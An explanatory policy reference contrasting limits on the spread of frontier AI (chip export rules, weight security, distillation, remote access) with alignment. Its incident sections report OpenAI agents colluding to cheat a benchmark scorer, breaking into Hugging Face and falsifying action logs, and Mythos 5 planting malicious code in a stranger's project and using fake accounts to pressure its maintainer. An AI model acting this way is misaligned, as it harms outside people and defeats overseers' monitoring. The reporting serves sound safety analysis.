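# Controlling the spread of frontier AI and ensuring its alignment: how the two policy aims differ, help each other and conflict

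## What do diffusion control and alignment mean in AI policy?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, such as the leading systems of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Governments pursue two aims with these models. The first, diffusion control, covers any measure that limits who can build, obtain or use frontier AI. Older writing often uses the term "nonproliferation", borrowed from nuclear policy. The second, alignment, means that a system pursues what its developers and legitimate users intend, even when nobody is checking.

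Diffusion control concerns who has access to a model, while alignment concerns how the model behaves. A government can succeed completely at one and still fail at the other. For example, a model locked in a single guarded building may still work against the people who built it, and a perfectly obedient model may be available for anyone to download. Diffusion control mostly addresses misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Alignment mostly addresses loss of control, which is harm from a system that acts against the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop.

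### The parts of a frontier model

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that a frontier company has to protect its finished model from thieves, along with the hardware, data and algorithms used to make it. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board.

The hardware supplies compute, the chips and processing time needed to train and run a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. This is a strong reason to watch chips, but it does not mean that chips are enough. The data include trillions of words scraped from the internet, examples that people wrote for training, human ratings of answers and, increasingly, text that other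 models generated. The algorithms are the model's design, the order of the training steps and much practical know-how, and a valuable algorithmic secret may be only one sentence long.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how training combines all this in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text and so picks up facts and patterns. In post-training, it imitates good solutions to problems and then earns rewards for solving hard ones itself.

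Training produces a file of numbers called the weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's file takes up several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to steal. Anyone who copies it gets the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and strengthen the model in harmful fields without the original developer knowing.

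### Four channels of spread

**Chips** are the easiest part to control, because they are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border. They give a buyer the means to train or run a model but no capability by themselves, since the buyer still needs data, methods and engineers. US policy on these sales has swung back and forth. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, eased exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. Officials now review these sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them.

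A model's weights can spread by theft or by publication. A thief gets one copy, but anyone can download an open-weight model as soon as it is released, and its developer cannot take it back. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that many Chinese companies publish their weights with detailed technical reports, while most top American models stay closed. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists can also download published weights. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

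**Remote access** lets people use chips and models that they do not hold. A Chinese company, for example, may train its models on rented Nvidia processors in a third country without importing any. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told reporters that losing all overseas compute might stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People can also use a finished model remotely, through a website or a programming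 interface. They receive answers but not the model's weights, so the developer can monitor and filter their use or cut them off.

**Distillation and published methods** spread AI capabilities without any transfer of equipment. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case from 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Developers also distil their own large models to make cheap versions for customers. The dispute is over unauthorised copying by competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of running over 16 million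 exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Observers disagree about how much distillation matters, though no serious one thinks it reproduces a whole model. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the primary factor. CNAS is more alarmed, partly because it thinks capable companies in a cutthroat market would not go to such trouble for nothing. But it concedes that measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which no outside analyst can do. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has recently fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model,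 and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American defences against distillation. That account comes from a single anonymous source. It is consistent with distillation speeding a developer up, but does not show how far the developer would get without it.

Methods also spread through published research papers and through researchers who change employers, and customs inspections cannot detect what those researchers remember.

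The channels reinforce one another. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that good chips, bought or rented, let a developer get more value from the outputs it has extracted. Distillation also reduces the developer's need for its own computing power, because American machines generate the training data. So a government that closes one channel makes the others more tempting but somewhat less useful.

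### When governments want diffusion

"Diffusion" also has a favourable sense in policy, the wide adoption of AI across an economy or among friendly countries. Both senses appear in the same debates. The Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Framework" of January 2025 restricted access to compute around the world. A month earlier, Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, had used "strategy of diffusion" for the opposite policy, exporting American AI as fast as possible so that it becomes established in foreign markets before Chinese products do. Winter-Levy contrasted this with a "strategy of control", which would keep the best chips and weights within a small group of allies, and a "strategy of leverage", which would trade access for concessions.

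The Trump administration rescinded the Framework, and CNAS (2025) describes the new approach as promoting US technology abroad rather than mainly restricting it. In practice it does both. The international pillar of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for exporting American AI to allies and partners and for stronger enforcement of export controls on compute. Another pillar encourages open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten its security. China also sees some forms of diffusion as desirable. According to AsiaOne, Beijing encourages distillation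 because small, cheap models are easier to put into factories, though it does not tell companies to distil American models.

Selling AI to allies and refusing it to rivals are consistent policies, but they conflict when a single act affects both. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, because it is a very effective way to win users everywhere but gives up control over who those users are.

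### What alignment means

Calling AI "aligned" requires saying what is aligned and with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three answers in common use. Some researchers mean that a model reliably does the task it is given. Others mean that AI systems do not worsen harmful social trends in the settings where they are used. A third group means that a very capable system does not pursue its own goals against human interests, up to and including taking control.

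Progress on alignment in one sense may not be progress in another. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up is clear progress for anyone who wants it to perform tasks reliably, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer. A minister who promises "aligned AI" could therefore be promising any of several things, and experts may not agree on which.

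The definition at the head of this section is close to a narrow technical one used in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), under which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A system can therefore be aligned and still be incompetent or produce bad results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction based on what the system knew. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, the paper classes that as a mistake. It uses "misalignment" only when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

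Harm alone does not show that an AI system is misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system has done nothing wrong. If transformers later cause a disaster, however, a purely retrospective test would classify it as misaligned. Großmann concludes that assessors must specify the intention in advance, because people can describe almost any bad outcome as "unintended" afterwards. The absence of harm does not show that a system is aligned either, since a misaligned system may not have harmed anyone yet.

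The words "including when nobody is checking" are there because a system that behaves well only when observed would pass an inspection and still be misaligned. Alignment assurance means judging whether a system is aligned, using tests, audits, standards and other evidence. It is separate from alignment itself, because a model might be aligned without anyone being able to show it.

### Safeguards are something else

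Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past them. Shah and colleagues treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI system as the adversary in misalignment, so the defences differ. To prevent misuse, a developer trains the model to refuse, watches for suspicious requests, restricts risky abilities to vetted customers and guards the model's weights. To deal with misalignment, the developer tries to supervise training better, then limits the model's access and monitors its actions as it would for an untrusted insider.

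A model can refuse every request for help with a bioweapon and still lie to its developer about how it passed a test. A model can also obey its user perfectly when that user is a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung emphasize this second case. They argue that nobody can carry out a plan with an AI system that doesn't reliably follow instructions, so successful alignment makes possible some kinds of misuse that failed alignment would have prevented. They think this tradeoff varies with the technique and the setting, and that some approaches could in principle avoid it.

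One example of the alignment problem is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI agents took part. Großmann quotes the evaluation organisation METR, which found that this was a "misalignment incident". Großmann also quotes one agent, which remarked that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then argued for continuing. Filters against malicious customers do not address this problem, because the harmful behaviour came from the agents themselves.

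Usage is inconsistent, however. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists the ways models go wrong and puts "harmful compliance", helping with a clearly dangerous request, in the same table as deception and resistance to shutdown. This grouping is logical because a model that complies when its developer wants it to refuse has departed from the developer's intent. The distinction is still worth keeping, because safeguards against harmful compliance have to withstand a hostile user, while safeguards against deception have to work on a model that may be trying to defeat them.

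### Whose intentions count

The developer, the user, the state and the public all have some claim to decide what an AI system should be aligned with, and they want different things. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses a scheme by the philosophers Gabriel and Keeling in which alignment involves the AI system, its user, its developer and society, and the interests of any two can conflict. An assistant may serve its developer's interests in ways that harm its user. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses principal-agent economics, which studies what goes wrong when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). An AI system has several principals, and they compete to define its task.

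Governments have begun to say which values AI should follow. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for frontier AI to protect "free speech and American values". Hendrycks and colleagues propose instead that a citizens' assembly deliberate and vote, and that developers train models on its preferences and update them regularly. Großmann doubts that any such target can be unique or stable, because people disagree, their views change, and AI systems may help to change them. Gabriel and Keeling answer that a fair process for choosing principles would be enough, even without agreement on values. Großmann accepts that this is better than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks it shifts the disagreement to what counts as fair.

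For policy, a more modest answer is to use what the developer has written down. Toner wants companies to disclose the goals and specifications they train their models to pursue, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in part. A published specification gives assessors something fixed in advance to test against, though it may still be a bad specification. And if someone else obtains the weights and retrains the model, it learns to serve the new holder's intentions.

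### Export controls, licensing and technical standards

An export control is a legal rule requiring government permission before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. It applies to the transfer, so the same chip may be legal to ship to one buyer but not to another.

Licensing, in AI policy, means that a company needs official approval before it develops or releases a model. This applies at home as well as abroad, whereas an export licence covers only a particular transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing suits AI, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather make developers partly liable for serious misuse.

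A technical standard is an agreed written requirement with a test that shows whether a product or process meets it. It covers a property of the product, such as how well a model withstands a specified set of jailbreaks, regardless of who the customer is. It is binding only when a law, a contract or a large buyer requires it.

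## Which dangers does each aim address, and which does it miss?

Whether an export control, a licence or a standard is worth having depends on what could go wrong without it. Most of the possibilities can be sorted by whether the model is aligned and how many people have it.

| | Few hold the model | Many hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | A state uses its obedient model to disarm or dominate the others | A terrorist group gets an obedient expert virologist |
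| **Misaligned** | A company's own agents break into another company | Thousands of businesses run a model that breaks rules to finish its work, and nobody can recall it |

An aligned model in few hands may be safe for its owner but still endanger others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state might use one to locate a rival's nuclear submarines, which would threaten the rival's ability to strike back, or to run domestic surveillance thorough enough to make a dictatorship permanent. Neither policy aim helps much against these dangers, because alignment makes the model more dependable for the state using it, and diffusion control, if it works, prevents anyone else from matching it.

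Diffusion control is mainly meant for the case where many people have an aligned model. If the model has a virologist's expertise and follows its user's instructions, most people will want its help with homework or vaccines, but a few will want to make a pathogen. The more copies of the model there are, the more likely it is that one of those few people has access to it.

Alignment research exists for the case where only a few organizations have a model but the model is misaligned. This happened in July 2026, when agents belonging to the company that built them attacked Hugging Face.

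The danger in the last cell is still mostly hypothetical. Suppose that thousands of businesses download an open-weight model and give it software jobs that take days. The model sometimes inserts bad code into a stranger's project to get past an obstacle. Its developer cannot see this and cannot withdraw the copies. Better alignment would remove the cause, and tighter control would mean fewer copies and somebody able to switch them off.

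The table simplifies how models spread. Millions of people can use a model even if only one company holds its weights, so the model counts as widely spread when considering misuse but narrowly held when considering recall.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Researchers also often divide AI risks by cause, into misuse, accidents and structural risk. An accident is unintended harm from a system that went wrong. Structural risk comes from the situation that people and states are in, such as a race in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but the result is still bad.

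Misuse mostly involves aligned systems, since a bad actor wants a tool that works. Accidents happen with misaligned systems, but also with aligned ones that lack relevant knowledge, like the power-grid agent that Shah and colleagues imagined. Alignment does little to prevent accidents caused by missing knowledge.

The table's main flaw is that it has no separate cell for structural risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build human-level AI would bring three dangers: the country that starts the race may lose it, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI because competitors cut corners on safety.

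Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could lead to war even if no system malfunctions. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and may tempt weaker states to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Because AI capability is harder to measure than the size of a missile arsenal, two sides could each go to war believing they had a good chance of winning. A state that expects its rival to pull far ahead within months has a reason to act before that happens. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that AI could cancel out nuclear deterrence, because countermeasures would defeat most of the imagined methods. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded fear would still make states quick to use force.

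Their third danger connects the types. If racing makes developers careless, a structural problem between governments ends up causing an accident inside a laboratory.

### Three pillars for rogue actors, deterrence for rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* builds its nonproliferation policy on three pillars, and each borrows from older controls on weapons of mass destruction.

Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers from delivering them to the wrong people. It is modeled on the tracking of fissile material. Officials would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and chips could report their own location.

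Information security protects the weights of the most advanced models from theft, much as governments protect other dangerous secrets. Some of this work is routine, such as fixing known security flaws in a developer's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues think insiders, including employees who might leak a model out of conviction, are a harder problem.

The third pillar, AI security, consists largely of what this reference calls safeguards. Governments would give AI companies reasons to screen requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen theirs for known pathogens.

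All three pillars are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect even rival superpowers to cooperate on this, since no government wants terrorists to have such tools. The chapter on AI security also covers loss of control. They see getting today's models to follow instructions as a well-defined technical task, but steering a population of AI systems that rapidly improve one another as an open-ended problem.

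*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence as the answer to the race between the great powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage the bid. To keep deterrence stable, the paper suggests that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what goes on inside them.

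So even according to a leading proposal for nonproliferation, it is unlikely to restrain a superpower. The proposal's three pillars also rest mostly on the assumption that the danger comes from outside the organisation that holds the model, but in July 2026 it twice came from inside.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. To prove it succeeded, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in.

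METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two investigators from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

Agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another through shared software, and about 1,200 eventually used this message board. Within four hours they had a method for producing the flag of any task without breaking in. They didn't use it because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the simple cheat would probably have worked.

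This led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scoring worked. One found working login credentials left exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents joined the effort to get further in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent took part. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because the results would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

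The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents were targeting the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5 per cent came from the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to the internal model was very tightly restricted. METR could not run it for its own experiments, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

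OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report, though METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it flags. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of it, so the counts may be somewhat off. The central finding doesn't depend on the counts, since the attackers' own messages record what they were doing and why.

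### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The actions occurred during 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, according to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned behavior in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

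The exercise was again to fetch a flag, this time from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests under permissive conditions to learn what a model can do, including what it can do for someone who wants to misuse it.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its goal through an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, a real person, noticed and refused. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports no real-world harm.

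The instructions may have been at fault. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI named five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what was forbidden online. Mythos 5 had also described the maintainer in its notes as a "persona", so it may have mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation at AISI. They went back to the point just before the model submitted its code and rewrote the summary of earlier work that it was relying on. The new summary included up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated human and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack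 would hurt anyone.

After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Clearer instructions would therefore have prevented most of the attacks, but not all of them.

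The researchers call the model's thinking "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. All 15 arguments favoured continuing the attack. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, which counts against a simple lack of ability as the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish the task, but they had no access to the training data and say that their evidence is indirect.

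They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or fewer. Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. The newer Claude models behaved much better, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested.

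Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during authorised tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Could limits on outside access have prevented either incident?

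Almost none of the measures in the previous section would have made a difference. OpenAI had obtained its chips lawfully, and nobody stole or published any weights. The British government's own testing institute would presumably have passed an export licence review or a customer check as a trustworthy recipient.

Safeguards come closest to addressing both misuse and misalignment. A filter that looks for hacking can interrupt it whether the idea came from the user or the model, so Anthropic's standard protections might well have stopped Mythos 5. But testers have to switch such filters off to measure how much a model could help an attacker.

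Keeping the model away from AISI altogether would also have prevented the British incident and spared one maintainer some trouble, but the model would have been just as inclined to behave the same way for its next operator. Anthropic later released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

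The two cases called for limiting the model's access to the outside world, which is different from limiting who has access to the model. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

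Monitoring can also fail. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier Claude incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. This is a reason to want models that are actually aligned as well as good external safeguards.

The events of July still offer some support for restriction. METR could read the agents' reasoning because one company held the agents and their records. Anthropic, after its own incidents, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases. Nobody could have done either if ten thousand separate operators had been running the same models. Keeping a misaligned model in few hands makes its misbehaviour easier to trace and correct, although it does not make the model aligned.

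### Would alignment alone be enough?

If researchers solved alignment, so that no agent went beyond what its operators wanted, incidents like the two in July would not happen. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument implies that a criminal gang would benefit from such an agent too. Mythos 5 would now serve a gang poorly, because it attacks strangers without being asked and leaves a trail of fake accounts.

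An aligned model serves its legitimate users, so it should turn the gang away while the developer runs it. This protection fails once the gang has the weights and can retrain the model.

Alignment offers even less protection against a hostile state, which doesn't need to steal a model if it can build one. The state's laboratory is the developer and its officers are the legitimate users. If the model plans an attack on a neighbour's power grid, it is doing what they intend, so by the usual definition it is aligned. Requiring alignment with humanity as a whole would not solve this, because the state would have to choose to train its own weapon that way, and it has strong reasons not to.

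Hendrycks and colleagues make a related argument from the rivals' point of view. A state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers everyone. If it keeps control, it becomes "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". Rivals have grounds for sabotage in both cases, so solving alignment would not calm them. It might even alarm them more, because a government is more likely to use a weapon it can rely on. The argument is weaker where the states trust each other, as nuclear-armed France and Britain do, and it rests on the logic of state rivalry rather than on any recorded case.

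Alignment could ease some of the structural dangers. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might help to verify arms control agreements, make states' promises to each other more binding, and produce enough growth to leave less to fight over. All of that requires systems that people can trust. It also requires governments that want such agreements, and no method of training AI can make them want one.

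It is more plausible that alignment should come first, even though it isn't sufficient. Losing control of a superhuman system might be permanent, while societies have recovered from terrible crimes and wars. Restriction may also only buy time, as Toner has argued, so that most actors will eventually have capable models anyway. The weak point of this more modest claim is its assumption that the world could recover from misuse. That is plausible for software, because defenders with the same obedient models can find and patch holes before attackers use them. An engineered pathogen is much harder to defend against, because the attacker would need to succeed only once, and the defenders would have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

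## How is the spread of frontier AI restricted, and how long does restriction hold?

Governments restrict the spread of frontier AI mainly through export law, applied mainly to chips. Developers also restrict who may use their models. Neither method keeps a capability scarce permanently. In late 2026, models that anyone can download match the best closed models after roughly three months overall and six or seven months in hacking.

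### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the executive branch list sensitive items and require licences to export them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA also exempts the Bureau from the usual duty to invite public comments before a rule takes effect, which helps explain how quickly chip policy changes. The Bureau used this exemption for its January 2026 chip rule.

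A company that wants to sell AI chips to a customer in Shanghai first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, mostly because of their total processing performance (TPP). This score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 990 × 16, or just under 16,000, which is above the entry's main threshold of 4,800.

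Whether a chip needs an export licence depends partly on its destination. Listed chips need one to go to China, which belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo. The regulations also set out whether officials should presume refusal or judge an application on its merits.

The company also has to check who the customer is. Since 17 November 2023 the licence requirement has covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so selling to a Chinese company's data centre in Norway would require a licence too. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to repeat this in May 2026 because an earlier announcement had confused the industry, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Officials also keep lists of foreign companies that face extra restrictions, which a listed company could avoid by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. A rule extending the restrictions to affiliates would have prevented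 this, but the Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it until November 2026.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an American chip designer shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule covers source code and technology, which means knowledge of how to develop, produce or use something. It matters a great deal to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

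### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The current chip controls began in October 2022 and at first covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise powerful. A year later the Bureau rewrote the limits to focus on processing power, and Nvidia then offered the H20, a much weaker processor. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

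The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious, sorting every country into three tiers. About 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and the rest faced limits on quantity.

The rule also put the weights of some advanced closed models on the control list (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Controlling a closed model makes little sense when people can download a better one, but exempting weaker closed models meant that the control on a closed model would lapse as soon as an open-weight model overtook it.

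Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but the administration dropped it 48 hours before the deadline, Kharon reports. The Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, but the text remained in the regulations. Companies had to judge for themselves what still applied, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's auditing office to decide whether the press release itself counted as a rule. The Bureau sent a planned replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government did not formally rescind most of the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

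### The position in December 2026

Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule also deleted entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. US export law now mainly covers hardware.

The January 2026 rule that eased H200 sales to China set conditions on them, and few chips arrived at first. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order, and they cannot exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples of each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff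 to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*), so he does not seem to have been the obstacle.

Much of the delay came from Beijing, which did not let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company had a US-licensed allowance of up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in one quarter. But in November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecasts, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

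Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one remotely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau explicit authority over such access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June. On 3 December the committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China that members want to add to the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The report does not name the bills, so it is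 unclear whether the Act is among them.

The administration has meanwhile acted without Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the administration's November rule. The rule controls the chip rather than treating the rental as an export, and it applies when the exporter knows how the data centre will use the chip. It requires a licence for "significant" compute, defined as anything above 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than frontier training uses.

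The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings on one network. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau, citing the risk of diversion, now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so parts of the rule may be challenged in court.

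### China's draft controls

China is developing its own controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

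The draft's exemptions are broad. It covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The United States took the opposite view of remote access in its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

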